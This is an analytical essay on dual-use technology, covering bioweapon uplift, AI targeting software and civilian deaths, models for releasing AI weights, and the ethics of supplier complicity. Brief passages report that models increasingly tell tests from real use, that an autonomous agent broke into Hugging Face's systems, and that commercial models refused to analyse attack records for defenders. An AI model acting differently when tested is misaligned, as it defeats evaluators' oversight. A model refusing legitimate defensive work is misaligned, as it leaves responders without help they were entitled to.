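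Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the public didn't get the first doses until December, mostly because of the time needed for trials and manufacturing. AI that speeds up only the design would therefore do little for defenders, just as AI that finds software flaws does little for a hospital that takes two months to install a patch.

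The sceptics reply that making a biological weapon has proved very hard. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), traces such failures to a lack of practical skills, which people acquire by working together over years and can't get from documents. The laboratory trial of novices supports this view, at least for 2025 models. Others reply that AI may eventually teach those skills, or direct machines that can do the same work.

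States have a further reason for restraint, because a contagious weapon can infect their own people. This risk does not deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and such groups are the main worry for those who study novice uplift.

Much of the dispute is about speed. Suppose an outbreak has infected 1,000 people when doctors notice it, and infections double every week. After 14 weeks it will have infected about 16 million. If defenders can stop it in seven weeks, the total is 128,000. Slowing the spread so that infections double every two weeks would also keep the total to 128,000 after 14 weeks. Masks, better ventilation and isolation might do this without anyone first identifying the virus.

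These measures also avoid the dual-use problem. An air filter in a school protects children from a virus whether it arose naturally, leaked from a laboratory or was released deliberately, and it gives an attacker no new ability. Governments can pay for such defences without agreeing on how likely an attack is. They can also use AI to detect outbreaks sooner, though a system that searches medical records for early signs of disease could also be used to monitor people for other purposes.

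## Estimating the net effect of supplying a capability

A government deciding whether to give an air force software that finds targets needs to estimate the net effect beforehand, and so does an AI developer deciding whether to release a model that helps both doctors and attackers. Officials can install better ventilation in schools without such an estimate, since they don't have to weigh it against any new danger.

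### Replacing old strikes or adding new ones

Suppose an air force without the software would make 60 strikes in a year and kill an average of one civilian per strike. With the software, the average falls to 0.4. If the air force still makes 60 strikes, 24 civilians die instead of 60. If it makes 150 strikes, 60 civilians die, the same number as without the software.

Nobody knows the number of strikes in advance, so suppose analysts estimate an 80% chance of 90 strikes and a 20% chance of 300. The expected toll is then 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 120, or about 53 deaths. That is below 60, but there is a 20% chance of 120 deaths, which is twice 60.

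The average is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the chance of 300 strikes is 29% instead of 20%, the expected saving disappears. If each strike kills 0.5 civilians instead of 0.4, the expected toll rises to 66. Most armed forces don't have good enough evidence to tell 0.4 from 0.5.

Undercounting deaths does not change the break-even point if official counts miss the same share with and without the software, because the break-even point depends only on the ratio between the two death rates. If the counts miss nine deaths in ten in both cases, it stays at 150 strikes. The estimate goes wrong if the software shifts strikes to places where a larger share of deaths goes uncounted, such as apartment blocks.

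The baseline of 60 deaths also leaves out deaths from other kinds of attack on the same places. If 10 of the extra strikes replaced artillery attacks that would have killed three civilians each, 90 people would have died without the software, which makes it look much better. This could easily happen in a battle like Raqqa, where American forces also fired unguided shells. In a campaign like the one in Somalia, the alternative to an extra strike may often have been no attack.

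### Capping the number of strikes

A cap makes the bad outcome less bad. The table uses the same probabilities and assumes that commanders obey the cap.

| | Deaths if demand is for 90 strikes | Deaths if demand is for 300 strikes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Software, no cap | 36 | 120 | 53 |
| Software, cap of 150 strikes | 36 | 60 | 41 |
| Software, cap of 90 strikes | 36 | 36 | 36 |

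With a cap of 150 strikes, the software can't raise the death toll unless deaths per strike turn out higher than forecast. But if commanders want 300 strikes, they give up half of them, and some of those might have protected soldiers or shortened the war.

Commanders could also get around a cap on strikes by putting more into each one. In the Coalition's records of its war on ISIS, one strike already covered about two engagements on average. A cap on munitions would be harder to get around.

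Some suppliers can enforce a cap themselves. A government that sells 150 guidance kits limits its customer to 150 bombs of that kind until the next shipment. A company that runs targeting software on its own servers can count requests and refuse any over the cap, but it loses that control once the customer has a copy of the software.

### Stun guns in Chicago

The number of extra uses is the hardest part of the calculation to guess, but an organisation that hands out a new weapon in stages can measure it. Chicago's police department handed out Tasers in stages. These weapons fire wired darts that disable a person with an electric shock. Until March 2010 only sergeants and field training officers carried them. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers.

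*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses the sergeants as a comparison group because they had stun guns throughout. It subtracts the change among sergeants from the change among patrol officers, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new policy. The table shows reported incidents in which officers used force, per 100 officers per month.

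| | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Gap | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.60 |

In the first period, patrol officers had about 0.52 more stun-gun incidents than expected from the comparison, and about 0.24 fewer incidents involving other kinds of force. So a little under half of the new stun-gun incidents replaced other force, and the rest were additional. The net increase of 0.28 is about a tenth of patrol officers' earlier level, but the evidence for it is weak, since the estimate only just passes the loosest usual test of significance.

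In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers, using materials that now covered health risks and officers' legal liability. The estimated effect then changed sign, to 14% less force than before. Ba and Grogger conclude that training appears to matter.

That second result is less secure. Patrol officers used force about as often after 2012 as they had before 2010. The estimate is negative because sergeants' use of force rose in the meantime, and whatever caused that may not have affected patrol officers. It is also hard to explain the sizes by officers swapping one weapon for another, since patrol officers had about 0.5 more stun-gun incidents and almost 0.9 fewer of other kinds.

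Injuries to officers fell, but injuries to civilians didn't change significantly in either period, whether counted per incident or in total. Cities often buy stun guns to reduce shootings, but police didn't shoot less. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) also found a large rise in stun-gun use and no fall in the use of firearms.

A 10% rebound would make little difference in the air force example. The air force would make 66 strikes and kill about 26 people instead of 24. The heavy-use scenario requires five times as many strikes as before. Strikes in Somalia rose 2.4-fold after Maven arrived, though looser rules probably explain much of that increase. Targeting software also creates more opportunities to use it by finding targets, whereas police officers have to meet a suspect before they can use a stun gun.

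The method applies to other settings better than the numerical estimate does. An air force could give the software to half its units, keep the rules the same for all of them, and compare the changes in strikes and deaths between the two groups. A short trial could still mislead. If Chicago had stopped measuring in 2012, it would have recorded an increase in force and missed what happened after the retraining.

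### Risk compared with what is already available

The baseline for judging a harmful use is what the attacker could do without the capability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies this comparison to AI models whose *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It defines *marginal risk* as the extra risk of deliberate misuse from these models, compared with the risk from closed models or older tools such as web search.

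They set out six steps for estimating the net effect. The table applies them to selling Saudi Arabia the weapon guidance kits that the Obama administration withheld in 2016.

| Step | Applied to the guidance kits |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Coalition aircraft hit ports, hospitals and funerals in Yemen |
| Describe the existing risk | The coalition already has modern aircraft and guided bombs |
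| Describe the existing defences | Lists of protected sites, United Nations investigators |
| Find evidence of marginal risk | What more kits would let the coalition do |
| Judge how easily new defences could work | Poorly, since a port cannot move or hide |
| State the uncertainties | Whether the coalition would use unguided bombs instead |

The last row matters most. If the coalition would otherwise have dropped unguided bombs, the kits make it easier to destroy a crane at a port, but they may also spare the houses next to a genuine military target. The marginal risk could be positive for one kind of attack and negative for another, so a single figure for the sale would hide that difference.

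Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't show by itself that open models add risk. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and high for fake sexual images of real people, because a model adapted to one person makes such images easy for anyone to produce.

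The second judgement depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but an analyst would have to redo the estimate now that Kimi K3, a downloadable model, has completed a simulated attack.

Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If every new model is 5% riskier than the best one already available, each developer can truthfully call the marginal risk small, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times the original. Also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date would reveal the growth.

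Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their steps cover only known kinds of misuse and don't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of holding it back.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Marginal risk concerns attackers, but published knowledge can also help people protect themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list factors that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. These include whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good fix exists, and how hard that fix is to spread.

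The attackers who gain most from a published discovery are skilled enough to apply it but not to make it, a range the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". A state laboratory may already know of the discovery, and an untrained person may be unable to use it. Publishing finished code instead of a description of the idea shifts the zone toward less skilled attackers.

A fix can be hard to spread even when everyone understands the problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in buildings across the world. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, which is even harder to fix because recognising people by voice is useful and a deep habit.

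Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of a technology that helps attack more than defense. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but not build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe saw a stronger case for disclosing software flaws, since a patch removes a flaw completely and can spread in weeks. That case is weaker now that AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

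When applied to target recognition, the scheme leaves out the civilians at risk, because they are on neither side. If an army publishes how its software recognises military vehicles, enemy soldiers can change their camouflage. A farmer has no comparable defence and will probably never read the paper. If the soldiers make their trucks look like tractors, the farmer may be in more danger than before. An offence-defence analysis of a weapon therefore needs a separate entry for bystanders.

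Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common argument for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing. If five laboratories each reason this way, each is right that its own restraint would change little, and all five publish. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a researcher instead ask which decision would be best if the whole field made it. This treats the problem as one of policy, but whether being replaceable excuses an individual supplier is also a moral question.

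### When both sides invest more

Knowledge that makes both attackers and defenders more productive may still favour one of them, depending on how far it goes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this for previously unknown software flaws. If a system has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders find *A* and *D* of them at random, the attackers are left on average with

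*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defenders have missed. The formula assumes that defenders repair whatever they find. The table shows a system with 100 flaws. Its last column is a variation in which defenders repair only 12% of what they find, which is roughly the share of reported flaws with a patch in Anthropic's November figures.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws left if they repair 12% |
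|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In the middle column, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and then help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. In the last column, the shift toward defenders never happens. The 12% will rise as maintainers work through the reports, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on repair, which the original formula assumes.

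The formula also leaves out new flaws that programmers introduce, and it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders.

Ground invasions follow a similar pattern in their model. When both sides have few troops, an attacker can mass its forces against a thinly held stretch of the front, but when both have many, the defender can hold the whole line. Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If the defender fires one interceptor per missile and each has a 50% chance of hitting, on average 5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 50 out of 100. Doubling both sides' stocks doubles the number that get through, unless the defender has enough interceptors to fill the sky, and they would get in each other's way long before that.

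The missile case is the closest to precision weapons, and it is discouraging because growth on both sides leads to more explosions. It also leaves out civilians, and stronger defences can make things worse for them, as the tunnels at Mosul did.

A shift towards defence is not always good. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and any war is also large. When offence has a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. A technology that moves two rivals from a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both worse off.

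### A model of releasing AI weights

A developer choosing how to release a model needs to combine these effects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), published after the release of Kimi K3, combines them in a mathematical model to compare four policies: keeping control of access; giving selected defenders access before publishing the weights; publishing the weights with safeguards; and publishing them with almost none.

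The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a withheld system or find a substitute. Defenders can also find substitutes, but perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for one and use whatever is freely available. If a group finds substitutes at a rate *λ* per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), which is also the share of the capability that publishing would add. The table shows this share after one year at Commey's illustrative rates.

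| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share that publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | very long | near 0% | nearly 100% |

With these rates, withholding hinders defenders more than it hinders the best attackers. That doesn't settle whether to publish, because withholding hinders opportunistic attackers most.

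Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harm over time, discounting later years, and subtracts a one-off loss for releases that cannot be recalled. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm grows faster than the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities. The scores have no natural unit, so only the differences between them matter. The last column shows how often each policy scored highest across 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs.

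| Policy | Score with the baseline inputs | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then publish | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Publish with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges raises the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and narrowing them cuts it to 7.7%. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% when it is in its highest. Amateur attackers therefore affect the ranking at least as much as the state agencies that dominate public debate.

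Giving defenders a head start works only if they put the AI to use before attackers find a substitute. With the baseline inputs, defenders need about five months on average, and a given defender has about a 72% chance of being ready in time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it could not raise that above one in nine. A developer can learn more from how quickly its partners install repairs than from the length of the head start.

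Few of the inputs have been measured. Commey lists six unknowns, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. There is some evidence on the first. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight systems were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. But some organisations can't run a published model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which most small hospitals don't have.

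The gap may also close for some tasks and persist for others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones on any measure that has a ceiling, but that on many measures without one, they don't. Success at writing an exploit for a known flaw probably has a ceiling, since the exploit either works or fails. The length of an operation that a system can run alone has no obvious ceiling. A developer might therefore expect a few months of protection for exploit writing and longer for running extended operations alone.

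Safeguards on AI models can obstruct defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's responders asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then used a downloadable model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 events. Commey treats this as one case without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

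The same reasoning helps with weapons. Export controls on drone components delay Russia little if resale markets supply the components, but may delay a small armed group much longer. One consideration in favour of selling weapons is that, unlike model weights, guidance kits get used up, and the seller can refuse to send more.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if people start using it to kill, but it can't withdraw published weights. Suppose a medical model would save 100 lives a year for ten years if its weights were published, but only 70 a year if the developer hosted it, because some hospitals can't send patient data to outside servers. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that attackers learn to kill 500 people a year with the model, and that the developer would notice and withdraw the hosted version after one year.

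| | If the model is safe | If attackers can use it | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 1,000 saved | 4,000 lost on balance | 750 |
| Developer's servers | 700 saved | 430 lost on balance | about 644 |

Publishing is better here, even though it can't be undone. The two options are equally good when the chance of dangerous use is about 8%, and above that the developer should keep control. An analyst can therefore weigh irreversibility as a disadvantage of publishing, but it does not rule out publication by itself.

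The comparison depends on the developer noticing the danger. If that took three years, keeping control would be worth less. Testing before release may not help much. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. They also say policymakers more broadly face an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

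Controlled access can also fail permanently. Thieves can copy weights from a developer's servers, and a government can cut off foreign users who have come to depend on a hosted model. Commey's baseline sets the one-off loss from controlled access at zero. As that loss grows, the share of combinations in which controlled access is best falls from 25.8% to 12.7%.

### Rare catastrophes

Expected values become unreliable when they depend mostly on a tiny probability. Suppose a biology model saves 200 lives a year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills ten million. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so the model does more good than harm in expectation. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, and the model does much more harm than good in expectation.

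An observer couldn't tell these two cases apart from experience, because ten years without an epidemic would be 99.99% likely in the first and 99.9% likely in the second. Experts' estimates for altered influenza viruses differed by a factor of at least 100,000, far more than the factor of ten that reverses the decision here.

Commey's model has the same weakness, since the analyst has to supply a value for irreversible losses before calculating anything. The model can usefully show how large that value must be to change the ranking, but it can't estimate the value.

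Air strikes are different because even a very deadly one kills hundreds of people, not millions. An air force's tail risk comes from the number of strikes, as in the one in five chance of 300 strikes, and a cap on that number can limit the risk.

### When a fixed limit works better

Weighing each case lets reviewers approve good proposals and reject bad ones, but its value depends on how often they make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. Suppose a developer considers 100 releases, of which 90 would each save 10 lives and 10 would each cause 1,000 deaths. Its reviewers approve all the safe ones and catch 80% of the dangerous ones. The approved releases save 900 lives and cause 2,000 deaths. A rule against all such releases would have been better, as it would be whenever reviewers catch fewer than 91% of the dangerous ones.

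If each dangerous release killed 100 people instead, the same reviewers' decisions would save 900 people and kill 200, so a ban would lead to 700 more deaths than review. Fixed limits therefore suit decisions where a single error would do enormous harm and is hard to detect beforehand, such as whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

Limits set in advance also help when the decision-maker gains from saying yes. A company that earns money from a release, or a commander whose troops are under fire, will tend to resolve doubts in favour of going ahead. A limit set earlier by people who don't face that pressure is harder to argue away.

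A fixed limit ignores relevant differences. AI companies often tie safeguards to a capability threshold, which Commey calls incomplete because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them. A limit can also outlast the conditions that justified it.

For air strikes, the two approaches can work together. Planners can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage for each target, while a fixed monthly ceiling on munitions limits the total, which that weighing misses. Someone other than the commanders who want more strikes would have to set the ceiling, and a supplier should not count on it if the user can lift it, as the American government did with its strike rules in Somalia.

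## Responsibility for harm that others do with a capability

A company can be right that its product will save lives overall and still help to kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that targeting software lets an air force make 90 strikes a year instead of 60 and cuts civilian deaths from 60 to 36. The original 60 strikes now kill 24 civilians and the extra 30 kill 12. Those 12 would probably have survived if the company had refused to sell the software.

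The simplest argument for selling ignores them:

1. The right choice is the one with the fewest expected deaths.
2. Selling leads to 36 deaths, and refusing leads to 60.
3. Therefore the company should sell.

Few people accept the first premise without exceptions, since it would allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A defender of the sale can answer that nobody knows in advance whom the extra strikes will kill. If the strikes fall at random on the same towns, the software lowers the risk for everyone who lives there. That answer fails if the air force starts attacking towns it used to avoid, because people there face a new danger so that people elsewhere can be safer.

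The company did not choose the targets or drop the bombs, though, and several arguments hold that this reduces its responsibility.

### Double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who discussed killing in self-defence. In the usual example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while another attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the first act is wrong and the second can be permissible.

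Applied to a sale of targeting software, the argument runs:

1. Selling the software is not wrong in itself.
2. The company intends the air force to hit military targets and spare civilians. It foresees some civilian deaths but does not intend them.
3. Those deaths are not the means by which the software does good.
4. The good is large enough to justify the deaths.
5. Therefore the company may sell.

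The doctrine was designed for cases where one person's act has two effects, but a sale also involves the buyer's intentions. When the Saudi-led coalition destroyed the cranes at Hodeidah, the makers of its bombs could say that they had foreseen such attacks but not intended them. The second and third premises would hold no matter how bad the buyer's purpose was, so an arms dealer who would prefer that nobody got hurt passes these tests as easily as a company that vets its customers.

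The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, and the doctrine of double effect doesn't specify whether harm counts for less when it comes about through someone else's decision. In *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, Uniacke notes that several writers assume dual-use dilemmas are cases of double effect, and asks whether the doctrine is relevant to them at all.

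Judgements about intention are also less neutral than they must be for the argument to hold. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who opposes a war may therefore conclude that the supplier intended the deaths, while a supporter may conclude that the supplier only foresaw them.

The doctrine is more useful for judging what the supplier must do. Plausible versions require people to minimise the harm they foresee, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that they must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. For a company, that could mean giving up revenue. If the company could have capped the air force at 60 strikes, the toll would have been 24 instead of 36. A company that refused a workable cap to sell more would fail this requirement, even though its software saved lives overall.

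### Doing harm and enabling it

Another defence of suppliers depends on how they contribute to the harm:

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
2. Enabling someone else's harm is morally like allowing it.
3. A supplier only enables.
4. Therefore a supplier needs less justification than the pilot does.

Moral theories differ on the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree.

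Philosophers also dispute the second premise. In the narrow sense, to *enable* harm is to remove an obstacle, such as a barrier in front of a rolling boulder, that would have stopped a harm already under way. Some think this is equivalent to allowing the harm, some think it is often no different from doing it, and others place it between the two.

Targeting software only partly fits the narrow sense. If an air force already wants to bomb a city and lacks only a list of targets, the software removes an obstacle. But when the software proposes a particular building, it is also part of the reason that building was hit. At Barisha, the deaths followed the commander's decision to attack the van, but the commander would probably not have faced that decision if Project Maven's software had not detected the van.

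### Doctors who treat tortured prisoners

Doctors face a version of the supplier's problem when a government asks them to treat someone it is torturing. Treatment helps the prisoner but may also make them fit for more torture. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) cites evidence of medical involvement in at least 40% of reported torture cases.

They measure *complicity*, or involvement in a wrong that someone else commits, by how much help a person can expect to give and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's aims. Two psychologists might examine the same prisoner for a file that the torturers will read. One reports an extreme fear of spiders and the other an anxiety disorder. Both reports are accurate, but the first helps the torturers much more.

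Their argument for sometimes treating the prisoner can be put this way:

1. Complicity counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it.
2. A prisoner's own request for treatment is a strong reason to give it.
3. A doctor who treats the prisoner because of that request does not share the torturers' aims, and can keep the help to them small.
4. Therefore treating the prisoner is sometimes right, even though it is complicit.

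The third premise holds only if the doctor is prepared to refuse when the authorities ask for something the prisoner does not want. It does not hold for a doctor who obeys because the authorities pay the salary, even one who hates torture, since earning that salary means deliberately helping the torturers.

Lepora and Millum also explain how doctors can limit the help they give torturers. Suppose a prisoner with a heart condition wants to survive, and the torturers want a certificate of fitness. The doctor should write only about the risk of death and leave out every other weakness the torturers could exploit. Doctors can also secretly collect evidence for later investigations.

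Shue (2016), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts that complicity can be right if it reasonably promises to lessen the wrong, but questions whether this applies to modern torture. CIA methods aimed to reduce prisoners to an infantile state, in which they may be unable to make a meaningful request. In their reply, Lepora and Goodin (2016) concede this point but argue that rejecting a request for that reason would abandon the victim and might reinforce the torturers' message that the prisoner is helpless.

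The strongest reason for a doctor to refuse is that a boycott by doctors might make torture harder to carry out. Lepora and Millum accept that a doctor should take this into account if refusing could foreseeably affect whether torture happens, but only as one consideration among several. A single doctor usually has no evidence that refusing would have this effect, while the patient's need is immediate.

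### Grading a supplier's complicity

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) sets out a more general theory. People who carry out a wrong together are all fully responsible for it, so they are more than complicit. A complicit person makes a secondary contribution that helps or could help to cause the wrong. The size of the contribution depends on how close it is to the wrong, how easily it can be reversed and how often it occurs.

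The table applies these measures to three kinds of supply.

| | Guidance kits | Targeting software on the company's servers | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the strike | Part of the bomb | Proposes the target | Distant, since others must adapt the model |
| Can the supplier reverse it? | Only by stopping the next shipment | Yes, by ending access | No |
| How often it contributes | Once per bomb | At every request | Without limit |

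The measures conflict. A company that hosts targeting software contributes more closely to each strike than one that publishes a general model, but the host can also shut the service down. If it learns of serious abuses and keeps the service running, its complicity grows with each request it serves.

Their threshold for complicity is low. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies the theory to fertility treatment, explains that a knowing and voluntary contribution is enough, whatever its purpose. Ignorance is no defence if the person ought to have known. By this standard, nearly every arms supplier is complicit in some wrong.

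Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), defends the low threshold because it makes people justify themselves before they are deeply involved. Slim also expects some readers to think the theory excuses wrongdoing too readily when the results are good. The review's best example is Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the Nazi war effort and kept more than a thousand Jewish workers alive.

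A weapons supplier has a weaker justification than the doctor. The prisoner can ask for treatment, but nobody asks the civilians under the flight path whether they want the air force to have better software. The supplier also usually profits from the sale, so its claim to be acting for those civilians resembles the paid doctor's excuse. The claim is more believable if the supplier has turned down customers who kill civilians on purpose, or sells a version that checks targets without proposing new ones.

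### Strawser's duty to use drones

All these arguments ask whether a supplier may provide a weapon. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces can have a duty to use one. The argument rests on what Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk:

1. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal risk that the goal does not require.
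2. For some justified missions, a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, without risk to a pilot.
3. Therefore commanders must use drones for those missions, other things being equal.

Greater accuracy would strengthen the argument for drones, but the argument does not depend on it. Strawser also denies that killing from a distance is new. He sees drones as a further step in a long history of moving soldiers away from their enemies, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). Complaints about killing from a distance are also old. The medieval Church forbade the use of archers against Christians, partly because archers could strike without being struck, according to Gross (2016) in *The New Way of War*.

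The condition "other things being equal" matters because soldiers on the ground may notice a family that a drone's camera cannot see. Walzer's requirement to accept extra risk for civilians' sake would then favour sending soldiers. RAND found that the plan to keep American troops out of the fighting at Raqqa had moved risk onto the city's residents.

Other objections concern the missions themselves. Hall describes critics, such as Jai Galliott, who argue that drone warfare violates proportionality, properly understood, and that governments should restrict it. Strawser's principle covers only missions that are already justified, so it cannot justify attacks that a government orders only because its pilots are no longer at risk.

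### Whether the law requires the most precise weapon

International law contains no specific duty to use drones or guided bombs. Gross found no treaty that requires drones and too little consistent state practice to create a customary rule. Most scholars who studied guided bombs after the Gulf and Kosovo wars reached the same conclusion about them.

Gross nevertheless thinks that a duty follows from the existing principles:

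1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so as to minimise harm to civilians.
2. If a force has a drone available that would do the job with less harm to civilians, using it is feasible.
3. Therefore the force must use the drone.

The argument does not require the most advanced weapon in every situation. Precision adds nothing if the enemy is spread across an empty desert. In a city, dust and glass can interfere with a missile's laser guidance, so a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate.

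Differences in wealth between countries are a harder problem. Gross cites estimates that 75 to 87 countries had drones in the early 2010s, but only 26 had types that were armed or had been armed before. A uniform rule would leave poorer countries to choose between breaking the law and fighting at a serious disadvantage, even in self-defence. Gross therefore prefers to interpret "feasible" according to what each state has. Rich countries would then have greater obligations, which could give them a reason not to buy the better weapon.

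A planner who relies on blurred video because the military mismanaged its supplies has probably not broken the law, since better video was not available. Even so, Margulies argues in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023) that the state has a separate duty of "constant care" towards civilians, which covers procurement, training and institutions, including access to better video and AI. The duty is only to act in good faith, so it varies with a country's resources. The Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the error in the American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

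Even a strong version of this duty would fall on the parties to a conflict, so it wouldn't oblige a company to sell. It also applies to the choice of means once commanders have decided to attack, so a force that used its most precise weapon every time could comply fully while doubling the number of attacks.

### Moyn's objection to humane war

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor, argues in *Humane* (2021) that making war less cruel makes it easier to continue. Set out in steps, the argument is:

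1. People turn against wars partly because they are cruel.
2. Making a war less cruel weakens that opposition.
3. A war that meets less opposition lasts longer, and goes on killing.
4. Therefore efforts to make war humane can prolong it and add to its harm.

Here, rebound means extra months of war rather than the usual extra strikes. If a war kills 1,000 civilians a month for a year, 12,000 die. If better weapons halve the monthly toll, the benefit disappears once the war lasts two years.

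Dorsey and Moffett, writing about military AI for the Lieber Institute, contend that terms such as "surgical strikes" hide the violence of war from the public. They also warn that people who have a tool tend to use it on problems it doesn't suit. They do not oppose all military use of AI, but they want to know whether it makes governments readier to use force, as well as whether each strike is lawful.

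The American drone campaign in Pakistan is mixed evidence for Moyn's argument. Strikes became rarer as the rules became stricter, which counts against it. But the campaign went on for years after the rules had cut civilian deaths to a handful, as the argument would predict. Nobody can say whether public anger would have ended the campaign sooner if civilians had kept dying at the earlier rate.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because cruelty often fails to stop wars. ISIS and its enemies fought for months in Mosul while thousands of civilians died. Opposing a reform so that deaths keep turning people against the war would also violate the doctrine of double effect, because it would use those deaths as a means. Moyn's objection is more persuasive as a reason to restrict wars and weapons together, for instance by requiring a legislature to renew its approval every few months.

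### Google, Palantir and Project Maven

Suppliers often say that refusing would change nothing:

1. If this company refuses, another will supply an equally good product.
2. The refusal would then prevent no harm.
3. A company is responsible only for harm that its own choice makes a difference to.
4. Therefore it may supply.

Project Maven is a real-world test of the first premise. The Pentagon originally chose Google as a technology partner. Google pulled out in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting, and Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi recounts. Palantir later provided the Maven Smart System, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that NATO acquired a version in 2025. Google's departure did not stop the project. It also could not have prevented the first use, because the software had already reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia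 in December 2017.

This supports the premise over several years, but the switch may still have delayed or weakened the system for a while. If a product would add 40 civilian deaths a year and a replacement takes six months to arrive, refusing to supply it prevents about 20 deaths. A fair test would compare Maven's progress after 2018 with what Google would have built.

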